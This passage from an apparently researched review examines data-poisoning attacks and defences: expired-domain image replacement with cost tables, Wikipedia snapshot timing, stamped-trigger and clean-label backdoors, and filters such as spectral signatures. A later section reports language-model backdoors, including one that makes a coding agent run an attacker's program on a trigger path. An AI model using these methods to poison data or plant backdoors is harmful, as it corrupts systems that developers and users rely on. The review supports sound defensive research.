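or about 0.15 cents per image. A larger budget buys more. The table shows what $1,000 would have bought in some of the datasets. The last column multiplies the share by the size of the dataset, and the figures in the last two columns are minimums.

| Dataset | Released | Images | On expired domains | Share for $1,000 | Images for $1,000 |
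|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig (faces) | 2010 | 60,000 | 6.48% | 0.32% | 190 |
| FaceScrub (faces) | 2014 | 100,000 | 4.51% | 0.61% | 610 |
| Conceptual Captions (CC3M) | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | 0.08% | 2,600 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | 0.05% | 204,000 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | 0.10% | 747,000 |

Older datasets tend to have more expired domains, but a new one can have them too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and by the day of its release an attacker could have bought expired domains hosting 0.1% of its images for under $1,000.

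The attack only reaches people who download the pictures after the attacker has bought the domain. To count these downloads, Carlini and colleagues bought six domains from each dataset and logged the requests, returning an error message each time so that nobody received an altered picture. They counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. LAION-400M had at least ten such downloads a month.

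### How few pairs a CLIP-type model needs

Captioned pictures from the web are the usual training data for CLIP-type models, which have two networks. One turns a picture into a list of numbers, and the other turns a caption into a list of the same length. Training takes a group of picture-caption pairs at a time and compares every picture with every caption. For one picture, the loss is

−log( exp(*s*₁) / (exp(*s*₁) + exp(*s*₂) + … + exp(*s*ₙ)) ),

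where *s*₁ is the picture's scaled similarity to its own caption and the other values are its similarities to the other captions in the group. The full loss also does the same for each caption against all the pictures.

Suppose a group has three captions. A photo of a dog scores 2 with its own caption and 0 with the other two, so its loss is 0.24. Now suppose an attacker pairs the same photo with a caption about basketball. The photo scores 0 with that caption, 2 with a caption about dogs and 0 with the third, so its loss is 2.24. Training lowers this loss by making the photo and the basketball caption more similar.

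Such a model can classify pictures without any labelled examples. The user writes a description of each class, such as "a photo of a basketball", and the model picks the class whose description best matches the picture.

Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, measured how few poisoned image-caption pairs would make a model misclassify images. For a targeted attack, they paired copies of the target image with captions that mentioned the wrong class. Training could respond by changing the captions' features instead of the image's, which would not help the attacker. They used many different captions so that changing the image's features would be easier than changing those of every caption.

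Carlini and Terzis poisoned three of the three million pairs in CC3M, and the model chose the attacker's class, out of 1,000 possible classes, 40% of the time. With 15 poisoned pairs in a dataset of 15 million, the success rate was 20%. A backdoor attack needed more poisoned pairs, and succeeded about 50% of the time when they stamped a small patch on 300 CC3M images, 0.01% of the dataset. In their tests, the number of poisoned pairs generally mattered more than their share of the dataset.

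In *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) repeated the backdoor attack at the same 0.01% poisoning rate and succeeded 100% of the time against a convolutional network. Against a vision transformer, they used ten times as many poisoned samples and succeeded 99.8% of the time. When they stamped the patch only on pictures whose captions already named the target class, a poisoning rate of 0.07% gave 95.0% success against the convolutional network but 19.0% against the transformer.

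These models are small by current standards, and those in the 2025 study classified only about 15–17% of clean ImageNet images correctly. Carlini and Terzis varied the size of their models and found the larger ones easier to backdoor, so a larger model isn't necessarily safer.

Attackers can also poison the captions, as in *ToxicTextCLIP* (2025). Its targeted attack stopped improving at about 35 poisoned samples per target image.

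### From control to a working attack

The 2021 attacks assumed that the attacker could choose both the picture and its caption, but someone who buys an expired domain controls only the picture. Most of the datasets for which Carlini and colleagues priced an attack were also far larger than CC3M. The researchers therefore tested whether the attack still worked under those conditions.

"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" tested whether an attacker could make a model misclassify chosen pictures by buying domains that host training images. The researchers chose ten target pictures and a wrong class for each. For each class, they selected 1,000 LAION-400M images whose captions contained the class name and whose domains were for sale. Buying all the domains would have cost at most $1,000. In their own copy of the dataset, they replaced the selected images with the target picture,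 then trained a CLIP-type model on it. The attack succeeded for 60% of the targets, with 0.00025% of the dataset poisoned per target.

In a second test on the same model, the researchers paired ten harmless pictures with captions that the dataset marks as unsafe. The safety filter of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, uses a CLIP-type model to recognise sexual or otherwise unsuitable pictures. When the filter used the poisoned model, it flagged about 90% of the harmless pictures.

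This is the best evidence that buying domains would be enough, but it comes from one trained model and 20 targets. It also shows that the $60 figure is incomplete, because $60 buys the cheapest 40,000 images regardless of caption, while the attack needs captions about a particular class. Carlini and colleagues did not test a backdoor at this scale.

### Edits that last only minutes

Other datasets store the content itself, copied from a site at intervals. Wikipedia, for instance, publishes regular snapshots of its articles. Volunteers often undo vandalism within minutes, but an edit that is live when the page is copied stays in that snapshot permanently. Carlini and colleagues call this frontrunning poisoning, because the attacker edits the page just before it is copied.

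A malicious edit succeeds only if it is made before the article is copied and is not reverted before then. The researchers estimated the probability of each from 18 months of public edit history and made no edits themselves. They concluded that an attacker who exploited the predictable timetable could have altered 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles. Of the 35 other language editions they studied, 22 were easier to poison than the English one.

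They don't expect anyone to reach such shares, because Wikipedia limits how fast users can edit and blocks abusive ones. The estimate is for article text, so it matters less for image classifiers, although some image datasets list images from Wikipedia.

The attack would be harder if Wikipedia copied its articles for each snapshot in random order. If the copying took 24 hours and moderators needed 2.5 hours to undo a bad edit, about 90% of such edits would miss the snapshot, because each would be live for only 2.5 of the 24 hours.

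Alternatively, Wikipedia could hold each snapshot for a day and apply trusted moderators' corrections before releasing it. Carlini and colleagues estimate that giving moderators a day instead of five minutes to make corrections would raise the share of vandalism they catch from 50% to 90%. Neither change would stop an edit too subtle for moderators to notice, and pages that few people watch would remain easier targets.

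### What hashes prevent and what they cost

For datasets distributed as lists of addresses, the maintainer can publish a cryptographic hash of each picture next to its address. A hash is a short code computed from a file. Changing even one pixel gives a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same code. After downloading a picture, the user's software computes the hash again and discards the picture if the two don't match.

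Hashes work well against split-view poisoning, but they also reject harmless changes. Websites often resize pictures, compress them again or replace them with sharper versions. Carlini and colleagues compared their 2018 copy of CC3M with a download from 2023:

| CC3M images | Number | Share of the original |
|---|---|---|
| In the 2018 copy | 3.3 million | 100% |
| Still online in 2023 | 2.9 million | 88% |
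| Still online with the same hash | 1.1 million | 33% |

A user who kept only pictures with matching hashes would therefore discard 1.8 million pictures, nearly all of them presumably harmless. A perceptual hash changes little when a picture is resized or compressed, so using one would save more of them. COYO-700M includes perceptual hashes, but an attacker can design a poisoned picture to match one.

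A hash also can't help if an attacker put the poisoned picture on the web before the maintainer compiled the list and recorded its hash, because the picture will pass the check. Carlini and colleagues suggest that users could trust a picture and caption only if the pair appears on many websites, but leave the details to later work.

The simplest remedy is to store the images instead of relying on other people's websites. *Public Domain 12M* (2024) does this for about 12 million copyright-free images. That is roughly 3% the size of LAION-400M, and the maintainers of larger lists generally can't republish the images in them.

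### Who adopted the remedies

Before 2023, PubFig and FaceScrub were the only datasets in the survey with hashes of this kind, and most of the popular download programs for them ignored the hashes. After Carlini and colleagues contacted the maintainers, hashes were added to six more datasets: CC3M, its larger successor Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B. The researchers also added a hash check to img2dataset, the program that made about three quarters of the requests to their domains.

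Checking images against the published hashes is optional, including for LAION-400M. Carlini and colleagues explain that many people would rather have an accurate model than a secure one. Publishing hashes therefore protects only users who turn the check on and accept losing the images that fail it. Nobody seems to have measured how many do.

Only some newer datasets include image hashes. The paper lists three that came out without them in 2023, after its first version had described the problem. But *DataComp* (2023), whose largest pool has 12.8 billion image-caption pairs, included a hash for every image as a "safeguard for data poisoning".

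*A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) recounts that LAION-5B went offline in December 2023 after a researcher found links to images of child sexual abuse in it. In August 2024, LAION, the organisation that maintains the dataset, released a cleaned version called Re-LAION-5B (LAION, 2024). Like the original, it is a list of image addresses. It also has a hash of each image file, according to heise online's *RE-LAION-5B*.

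People were still downloading images from lists of web addresses in 2026. *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (2026) reports a download of DataComp's images that was under way in April. *Theia* (2026) used Incidents1M, a labelled image dataset that also comes as a list of addresses. Its software replaced dead links and guarded against incomplete files and error pages saved as images. Those precautions would not catch a complete, valid image that someone had swapped for the original. *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) checked that its LAION links still worked, which would not catch a swapped image either.

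In May 2025 the US National Security Agency, two other US agencies and partners in Australia, New Zealand and the UK adopted this advice in *AI Data Security*. The guidance recommends that maintainers publish hashes, that users check them, and that sites randomise their snapshots or delay them for review. According to the guidance, Wikipedia still takes snapshots twice a month at known times. The guidance also repeats the $60 and $1,000 figures from the 2023 paper, so it doesn't show what the attack would cost today.

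### Evidence of real poisoning

Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that someone had already used split-view poisoning by searching for domains that had changed hands and now returned different images. Among the CC3M domains with more than ten images, they found one. Its new owner was a reseller who answered every request with an advertisement.

They found no such case in LAION-400M, but that search was less thorough. By August 2022, 183 million of its pictures had changed noticeably, and the researchers could inspect only a few thousand of the millions of domains involved, so they could have missed a small attack. Still, Carlini (2023) says in the slides for a talk, *Poisoning web-scale training datasets is practical*, that about 6,000 papers on attacking machine learning had been followed by almost no "real" attacks.

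Nobody seems to have documented a deliberate split-view attack on an image dataset since then. The uploads of portable oven images mentioned at the start were a real attack, but they targeted a search engine's results.

The evidence for an accidental backdoor is better. While testing a filter for poisoned data, Huang and colleagues found 798 nearly identical pictures of a birthday cake in CC3M, all with the same caption. The pictures make up about 0.03% of the dataset, three times the proportion used for the deliberate backdoor. A trigger reconstructed from a model the researchers had trained on CC3M made that model choose the cake caption for 92.38% of ImageNet test pictures. A trigger from a publicly downloadable model trained on Conceptual 12M worked on 98.92%. As far as anyone knows, the repeated pictures came from the web without an attacker's involvement.

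## The costs of the attacks compared

The table below compares ten attacks from the previous sections on the five costs, using one representative experiment for each. A star marks a crafting time that excludes the training of surrogates or generators.

| Attack | Crafting | Poisons | Knowledge | Access | Visibility | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faint trigger with false labels, face recognition | Seconds | 115 (0.02%) | None | Pictures, labels, test image | False labels | 54% to 97% success |
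| Flipped labels only (FLIP), CIFAR-10 | About five full training runs | 1,000 (2%) | Training images, similar network | Labels, test image | False labels | 99.4% success |
| Bullseye Polytope, fixed extractor | 7 minutes* | 10 of 500 (2%) | Similar extractors | Correctly labelled pictures | Noticeable noise | 57.75% success |
| MetaPoison, CIFAR-10 | 6 GPU-hours | 500 (1%) | Training images, network design | Correctly labelled pictures | Up to 8/255, slight colour shift | 40% to 90% success |
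| Gradient matching, ImageNet | Under 4 GPU-hours* | About 640 (0.05%) | Similar data and network | Correctly labelled pictures | Up to 8/255 | 8 of 10 targets |
| Sleeper Agent, CIFAR-10 | Two and a half training runs | 500 (1%) | Similar data and network | Correctly labelled pictures, test image | Up to 16/255 | 85% success |
| Checkerboard, CIFAR-10 | Under 0.1 seconds | 20 (0.04%) | None | Correctly labelled pictures, test image | Up to 10/255 | 95.72% success |
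| Generator, CIFAR-10 | 42 hours on 8 processors* | 3% | Training images, network design | Correctly labelled pictures | Small drop in accuracy | 4.29 points of accuracy lost |
| Patch noise on every picture, CIFAR-10 | Under 3 seconds | 50,000 (100%) | Class labels | The whole dataset | Faint patches, useless model | Accuracy of 13.54% |
| Replaced web pictures, CLIP-type model | None | 1,000 (0.00025%) per target | Captions | Expired domains | Pictures that don't fit their captions | 60% of targets |

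Many of these figures are not directly comparable. MetaPoison's 6 GPU-hours are for a small network on CIFAR-10, while gradient matching's 4 are for ImageNet, whose pictures have 49 times as many pixels at the usual size of 224 × 224. The researchers also used different processors, and two rows give an amount of training instead of a time. The most reliable timings come from papers that ran rival attacks on one type of processor, such as the Bullseye Polytope and Checkerboard papers. The success rates aren't directly comparable either, because the victims and goals differ.

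### What the attacks share

All the attackers in the table put a signal into the data without interfering with the victim's training procedure. Ordinary gradient descent learns the signal because doing so lowers the loss. *TraceGuard* (2026) generalises this into a condition for success. The poisons must together shift the model's behaviour by some minimum amount, so at least one pattern must recur among them and have enough combined effect. A pattern that appears in every poison can have a weak effect in each, while a rarer one needs a stronger effect. The condition is very broad, since the pattern could be a white square or a direction in the gradient that no person could see.

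Crafting the poison takes almost no time when the attacker can put the signal itself into the training set, as with a stamped trigger, a checkerboard or a target picture under a false caption. It takes much more computation when the attacker has to reproduce the effect of images they can't include. Gradient matching reproduces the effect of training on the target image with a wrong label. Sleeper Agent and FLIP reproduce the effect of training on images that carry a visible trigger, and FLIP does so without altering any picture. The generator attack also needs a lot of computation, in its case because the network keeps learning the right answers from the clean 97% of the training set.

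### The same rules for every attack

In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) built the shared benchmark used for some of the transfer results in earlier sections. They first rebuilt four attacks in roughly their original settings, where success rates ranged from 69% to 92%, then changed one condition at a time. Limiting perturbations to 8/255 cut feature collision's success rate from 92% to 7%, but Convex Polytope's only from 88% to 80%. Random flips and crops, together with input scaling, cut the success rate of Turner and colleagues' clean-label backdoor from 86% to 1%.

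The benchmark used the same bound of 8/255, the same budget and the same randomly chosen images for every attack. On CIFAR-10, the attacker had 25 poisons among 2,500 images in the fixed-extractor tests and 500 among 50,000 in the from-scratch tests. On Tiny ImageNet, the attacker had 250 poisons.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, known extractor | CIFAR-10, unknown extractor | CIFAR-10, from scratch | Tiny ImageNet, known extractor | Tiny ImageNet, from scratch |
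|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22% | 7% | 1.33% | 49% | 4% |
| Convex Polytope | 33% | 7% | 0.67% | 14% | 0% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 85% | 8.5% | 2.33% | 100% | 44% |
| Gradient matching | Not tested | Not tested | 26% | Not tested | 32% |
| Turner and colleagues' backdoor | 5% | 6.5% | 1% | 3% | 0% |
| Hidden Trigger | 10% | 9.5% | 2.67% | 3% | 0% |

Bullseye Polytope is clearly the best attack on a known extractor, and gradient matching is clearly the best against networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10. When the extractor was unknown, no attack on CIFAR-10 reached a 10% success rate, and the differences are too small to rank the attacks. On Tiny ImageNet, Bullseye Polytope succeeded in 11 of 25 trials and gradient matching in 8 of 25, which is weak evidence that Bullseye Polytope is better there.

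The ranking also changes with the number of poisoned images. When the attacker knew the feature extractor, Convex Polytope succeeded more often than feature collision with 25 poisoned images (33% against 22%) but less often with 250 (49% against 93%). But each class in that test had only 250 images, so an attacker using 250 poisoned images had altered an entire class.

### Accuracy lost and backdoors gained

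The benchmark covers only attacks meant to cause a particular wrong answer. Khan and Abusager, whose digit experiment illustrated the difference between an availability attack and a backdoor, compared the two under one protocol. They trained three simple classifiers on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, which has small grey pictures of clothing instead of digits, with poisoning budgets of 5%, 10% and 20% of 8,000 training images. The table gives the results for the 20% budget.

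| Dataset | Classifier | Accuracy lost to flipped labels, points | Accuracy lost to stamped trigger, points | Success rate of the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Logistic regression | 7.05 | 0.25 | 98.84% |
| MNIST | Linear support vector machine | 4.95 | 1.15 | 99.56% |
| MNIST | Random forest | 0.75 | 0.50 | 100% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Logistic regression | 5.00 | 0.95 | 98.67% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Linear support vector machine | 6.00 | 3.30 | 99.39% |
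| Fashion-MNIST | Random forest | 0.20 | 0.10 | 100% |

With 1,600 false labels, the attacker could either plant an almost perfect backdoor or lower accuracy by at most 7 points. The random forest was the most accurate classifier and resisted flipped labels best, but it was also the easiest to backdoor, so neither high accuracy nor resistance to one attack shows that a classifier is safe from other attacks.

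Each result comes from a single run. On Fashion-MNIST, the support vector machine lost more accuracy with 10% of labels flipped (6.6 points) than with 20% (6.0 points), which suggests that differences of half a point mean little.

### Costs that the timings leave out

Training a surrogate can take far longer than crafting the poisons, as it would for gradient matching on ImageNet. Repeated searches and discarded poisons also add computation. Fowl and colleagues restarted the search for each picture's noise several times, and Hidden Trigger discarded most of the poisons it made.

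An attacker who wants to know in advance whether the poisons will work must train a model like the victim's. This can take a lot of computing even if making the poisons takes none. Carlini and Terzis needed about 100 GPU-hours to train one CLIP-type model on the three million images of CC3M, and about 600 for a dataset of 15 million. Measuring their backdoor's success rate at three poisoning budgets took about 10,000 GPU-hours. Most attackers would have to rely on published results or a test with a smaller model.

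An attacker also needs more images per success when the victim's feature extractor is unknown. In the benchmark, Bullseye Polytope used 25 poisons per target and succeeded 85% of the time on a known extractor and 8.5% on unknown ones. An attacker with many possible targets would therefore use about 29 poisons per success on the known extractor and 294 on unknown ones. More varied surrogates improve the success rate on unknown extractors. When Schwarzschild and colleagues crafted feature-collision poisons on several network designs, that rate rose from 17% to 69%, though only with a whole class poisoned, while the rate on the known extractor fell from 93% to 79%.

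The attacker may not know the exact target picture either. Flipping the picture left to right cut feature collision's success rate from 92% to 7% and Convex Polytope's from 88% to 40%.

### Which attackers each saving lets in

With gradient matching and downloadable surrogate models, anyone with one good graphics processor can now compute the altered pictures for a targeted attack on a large dataset. Most of these people still have no way to get hundreds of such pictures into one class, so the reduced computation mainly helps insiders and large contributors, who already have that access.

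A ready-made pattern such as the checkerboard reduces both the skill and the computation needed. It suits someone who contributes a few pictures to a dataset and can later show the classifier a picture containing the trigger. False labels take even less work, but usually only a paid labeller, an insider or the buyer of an expired domain can supply them. Adding noise to every picture takes almost no work, but only the dataset's owner can do it.

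To estimate how many pictures an outsider might supply, Schwarzschild and colleagues searched Google Images for each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and counted the results by source. The largest source for each class supplied between 5 pictures (for frogs) and 14 (for dogs). The five largest sources of frog pictures supplied only 20 in total. They concluded that 25 poisons in a class of 250 is a large budget in practice. Someone who buys expired domains can easily exceed that number, but only in a dataset that lists pictures on those domains.

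A backdoor can be weaker when the attacker has images from only one class. In *Efficient Backdoor Attacks for Deep Neural Networks in Real-world Scenarios* (2023), attacks on CIFAR-10 were more successful when the attacker could use images from more classes. With only one class available, poisoned images with correct labels were less effective than those with false labels.

A small number of poisoned images is not always hard to find. Huang and colleagues found that backdoor images lie unusually far from their neighbours in a CLIP-type model's feature space. Their detectors can check a dataset the size of CC3M in 15 minutes on four processors, a small fraction of the time needed to train on it.

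Three goals remain hard to achieve. An outsider can't noticeably lower a classifier's general accuracy without poisoning a large share of its data. Making an unknown network misclassify one clear, unaltered picture takes computation, many poisons and luck. Clean-label backdoors can work with very few poisons on small pictures, but the number needed is unpredictable. Checkerboard's inventors found that SIG's faint wave succeeded 92.5% of the time with a tenth of the target class altered. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* reports only 48.18% for SIG at the same share, and 1.78% for Turner and colleagues' attack. The researchers had to alter half the class to get backdoors worth testing.

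### Number against share

Papers often give the poison budget as a share of the training set. A larger training set forces an attacker to add more poisoned images, and is safer for that reason, only if the attack's success depends on their share of the set rather than their absolute number.

Schwarzschild and colleagues kept the share of poisoned images at 1% while enlarging the training set from 500 to 50,000 images. They ran each attack in its original setting.

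| Attack | 5 poisons | 50 poisons | 200 poisons | 300 poisons | 500 poisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 46% | 63% | 76% | 72% | 78% |
| Convex Polytope | 100% | 88% | 76% | 55% | 26% |
| Turner and colleagues' backdoor | 6% | 10% | 4% | 30% | 92% |
| Hidden Trigger | 26% | 50% | 56% | 59% | 53% |

Poisoning 1% of the data could therefore mean almost certain failure or almost certain success. The clean-label backdoor seems to need a minimum number of poisons, somewhere above 200 in this setting. But Convex Polytope became weaker even though the attacker had a hundred times as many poisons, so the number alone doesn't determine success. It probably weakened because the victim retrained only the last layer, which has too few weights to fit every image in a large training set.

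The best evidence from image models that a backdoor needs a constant number of poisons, regardless of dataset size, comes from CLIP-type models. Carlini and Terzis stamped a trigger on 300 pictures and varied the size of the dataset from 50,000 to three million. The backdoor was equally strong throughout, although the share of poisons fell from 0.6% to 0.01%. With 75 poisons, it stayed strong up to a million pictures and then weakened. They measured strength by how similar the model's features were for different pictures with the trigger, because measuring success rates would have meant training too many models.

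A rough calculation explains why clean data may matter so little. Training works through the pictures in batches, and each poison supplies an equal part of the gradient for its batch. If *P* is the number of poisons, *E* the number of passes through the data and *B* the batch size, their total push on the weights is proportional to

*P* · *E* / *B*.

Over 30 passes, 300 poisoned pictures add up to about nine full batches of 1,024, whether the dataset has 50,000 pictures or three million. Clean pictures weaken the backdoor only if training on them pushes the same weights in the opposite direction, and training on pictures without the trigger hardly does this. The calculation ignores forgetting, however. In a larger dataset, more clean batches come between one poisoned picture and the next, which may be why 75 poisoned pictures stopped being enough.

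The number of poisons needed still varies between experiments. *CleanCLIP* (2023) reports 95.26% success with 75 stamped pictures in CC3M, whereas Carlini and Terzis reached about 50% with 300 in the same dataset. *ToxicTextCLIP* held the share of poisons constant and found that success rose quickly as their number increased, then levelled off. Its attacks needed more poisons on a dataset with noisier captions.

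### The evidence from language models

The largest test of whether poisoning depends on the number of poisoned samples or their share of the training data used text rather than images. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and trained the larger models on proportionally more text. Each poisoned document contained a trigger phrase followed by random gibberish, and the backdoor counted as working if the trained model also produced gibberish after the phrase.

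The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded at every size with 250. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and only 0.00016% of the largest model's. The pattern also held in fine-tuning, where increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the success of a fixed number of poisoned examples.

Anthropic, which ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, describes the behaviour as simple and low-stakes, and says it is unclear whether the result holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. It also argues that the finding helps attackers less than it seems, because their main difficulty is getting any document into the training data, and an attacker who can place one web page there can simply make it longer. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean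 text slowly weakened a related backdoor, but did not test whether their backdoors would survive the later training that turns a language model into an assistant.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this with a more harmful behaviour in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining text for three models, then trained the models on clean data to carry out tasks by typing computer commands. The backdoor made a model run a program from the attacker's website whenever a request mentioned a file path containing "anthropic". The poisoned texts stated this rule in ordinary prose, such as a note about a software change.

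The largest model, with 4 billion weights, had a reported success rate of 92.7%. To get that figure, the researchers ran each request 32 times and counted a success if the harmful command appeared at least once. The command appeared in 50.9% of single runs. The counting method can make a weak backdoor look strong. If every run had the same independent chance *p* of producing the command, the reported rate would be

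1 − (1 − *p*)³²,

which reaches 92.7% when *p* is only about 8%. Counting this way makes sense for an attacker who needs one success in many tries, but it isn't comparable with the success rates of image backdoors, which normally count each test image once.

The study gives little support to the idea that this kind of behaviour takes a constant number of poisoned documents. A budget of 0.1% was roughly half a million documents. In five smaller tests with 250 documents, the finished models never produced the command, so 250 is not a universal threshold. With 50,000 documents and a rare string of characters as the trigger, the reported rate was 0.6% for the smallest model, 20.8% for the middle one and 0.8% for the largest. These were single runs, and results at 0.1% varied widely between repeats, so the tests don't refute a constant number either.

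*SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs meant to teach a language model to misuse its software tools. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples produced a backdoor, even when poisons made up almost half of the data, and most successful runs used about 1,000 or more. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data, but this attack needed several times the 250 that were enough to make a model produce gibberish.

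### What carries over to image classifiers

*From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey, cites the 250 documents as evidence that poisoning in general depends on the number of poisons rather than their share of the training set, which is too broad a claim for images. It fits best where the poisons carry a trigger that no clean picture contains, as in the CLIP experiments, and badly where training on clean pictures counteracts the poisons. For example, noise that ruins a classifier when it covers every picture does little harm when a fifth of the pictures stay clean, and pGAN's poisons became less effective in larger training sets even at a constant share.

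The figure of 250 for language models doesn't apply to image classifiers. A language model typically reads each document once or a few times, while an image classifier may pass through its training set 100 times or more, so each poisoned picture affects the weights far more often. A clean-label attacker also can't poison more pictures than the target class contains. Nobody seems to have repeated the language-model experiment with ordinary labelled pictures, planting the same number of stamped images in datasets of very different sizes and training larger networks on the larger sets.

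## Defences that detect or weaken poisons

A hash can show that a picture has changed since its publication, but not that it was poisoned from the start. To find or disarm such a picture, defenders need a trace that the attack leaves in the data or in training. Availability attacks lower accuracy, which exposes them and gives defenders a natural advantage, as Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2021) point out in *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*. Targeted attacks and backdoors leave subtler traces, which vary from attack to attack.

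### Labels that do not fit the picture

The simplest filter, proposed by Yang and colleagues, who also built the 2017 poison generator, uses the loss to check models that keep learning from incoming images. The developer counts a warning whenever the model's loss on a new image exceeds a threshold. After enough warnings, the developer tests the model's accuracy on clean images.

The usual loss function is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives to the label. A label given 99% has a loss of 0.01, and one given 1% has a loss of 4.6. Retraining already computes the loss, so the check adds almost no computation.

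On MNIST, every poison had a clearly larger loss than any normal image. Yang and colleagues give no detection rate, though, and all their poisons had false labels. A correctly labelled poison usually has a low loss, so it passes the check. The check also needs a model that is already accurate, because an untrained network has a high loss on everything.

Deep k-NN looks for the same mismatch in feature space, much like Dey and Islam's check for flipped labels. It removes an image if its label differs from the most common label among its *k* nearest neighbours. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) describes it as a defence against feature collision and Convex Polytope. It suits these attacks because a frog image with the features of an aeroplane has aeroplanes for neighbours.

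The filter misses most poisons. Han and colleagues ran it on CIFAR-10 with 500 poisons at each of three perturbation bounds. On average it found 34 to 115 of the feature-collision poisons, 65 to 219 of the Bullseye poisons and 19 to 56 of the gradient-matching poisons. Bullseye's success rate still fell from 95–100% to 0–20%, so removing a minority of the poisons can be enough to make most attacks fail.

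Geiping and colleagues got a much worse result with the same number of Bullseye poisons: the attack's success rate fell only from 100% to 75%. The number of neighbours may explain the difference. Poisons that crowd around one target are each other's neighbours and share a label, so a filter that checks only a few neighbours does not detect them. Han and colleagues used 5,000 neighbours, ten times the number of poisons.

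### A second group inside a class

When an attacker stamps a trigger on images of aeroplanes and labels them "bird", the bird class contains both real birds and stamped aeroplanes. The two groups overlap in their raw pixels because photographs vary so much. They separate in the features of a network trained on them because the network has learned to amplify the trigger.

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, turned this into a filter. The defender trains a network on the suspect data, collects the features of every image in a class and subtracts their average. They then find the direction *v* in which the features vary most, and score each image by

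score = ((features − class average) · *v*)².

The defender removes the highest-scoring images from every class and trains a new network from scratch. The defender removes 1.5 times as many images as the largest number of poisons they expect, which in practice is a guess.

The direction *v* is useful because a group of poisoned images adds variance along the line between its average and the average of the clean images. If a share *ε* of the class is poisoned and the two averages are a distance *D* apart, the extra variance is *ε*(1 − *ε*)*D*². For example, if the ordinary variance is 1 in every direction, 5% of the class is poisoned and *D* is 12, the extra variance is 0.05 × 0.95 × 144 = 6.8, so *v* points along the line between the averages.

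Tran and colleagues prove that the filter separates the groups reliably if *D*² is at least 6/*ε* times the ordinary variance. This guarantee requires a larger *D* when the poisoned group is smaller: about 11 times the ordinary standard deviation if 5% of the class is poisoned, and about 24 times if 1% is.

Tests of the filter on CIFAR-10 used small triggers, some of them a single pixel. With 250 poisons, the networks misclassified about 90% of triggered images. The filter often removed every poison, and after retraining, the misclassification rate was within 1% of that of a network trained on clean data.

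Activation clustering, from *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018), looks for the same two groups in another way. The network classifies both a clean bird and a stamped aeroplane as "bird", but for different reasons, so their activations in the last hidden layer differ. The defender compresses these activations to a few dimensions and uses the k-means algorithm to split each class into two clusters. The algorithm splits clean classes too, so the defender needs a further rule, such as distrusting a cluster only if it is much smaller than the other.

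Tamang (2026), in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, tested both filters on images that had a white square added and a false label. The images came from CIFAR-10 and PneumoniaMNIST, a set of small chest X-rays in two classes. The spectral column gives the chance that the spectral filter ranks a random poisoned image as more suspicious than a random clean one, so guessing scores 0.5.

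| Dataset | Poison budget, share of training set | Poisons as a share of the target class | Poisons found by clustering | Spectral ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PneumoniaMNIST | 1% | 4% | 99.6% | 0.986 |
| PneumoniaMNIST | 5% | 16% | 99.8% | 0.940 |
| PneumoniaMNIST | 10% | 28% | 99.5% | 0.894 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 9% | 91.6% | 0.934 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 33% | 96.0% | 0.811 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 50% | 0% | 0.545 |

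In the last row, clustering found nothing, although the backdoor worked on 97.2% of triggered images. Tamang's filter flags a cluster only if it holds at most 35% of its class. The attacker had added 5,000 poisons to a class of 5,000, so the poisoned and clean groups each made up half of the class and neither cluster was small enough to flag.

Tamang does not explain why the spectral filter fails, but the scoring formula may explain it. The class average lies between the clean images and the poisons, and moves towards the poisons as their share *ε* grows. If the two groups are a distance *D* apart, clean images lie about *εD* from the average and poisons about (1 − *ε*)*D*. When poisons are an eleventh of the class, their squared distance is 100 times that of the clean images. At a third of the class it is four times as large, and at half it is the same, so the score no longer separates the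 two groups.

An attacker has little reason to exploit this failure by using 5,000 poisons, because attacks with 500 already succeeded 91.7% of the time. False alarms are a bigger problem in practice. On clean CIFAR-10 data, clustering flagged no images in three of Tamang's five runs, but about 1,500 and 1,700 in the other two.

### Poisons that blend in

Both filters often fail when the poisons have correct labels. Saha and colleagues tested spectral signatures on their Hidden Trigger poisons, searching only the poisoned class, which had 800 clean images and 100 poisons. The filter flagged 135 images. For most pairs of classes, none of these was a poison, and in the best case the filter found almost half of the poisons. Picking 135 images at random would have found about 15.

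Poisons made by gradient matching are hard to detect by looking for unusual images. In *Witches' Brew*, Geiping and colleagues altered 2,000 of the 5,000 images in one class and then removed the 500 most unusual ones. Of those 500, 248 were poisons, whereas a random selection would have included about 200.

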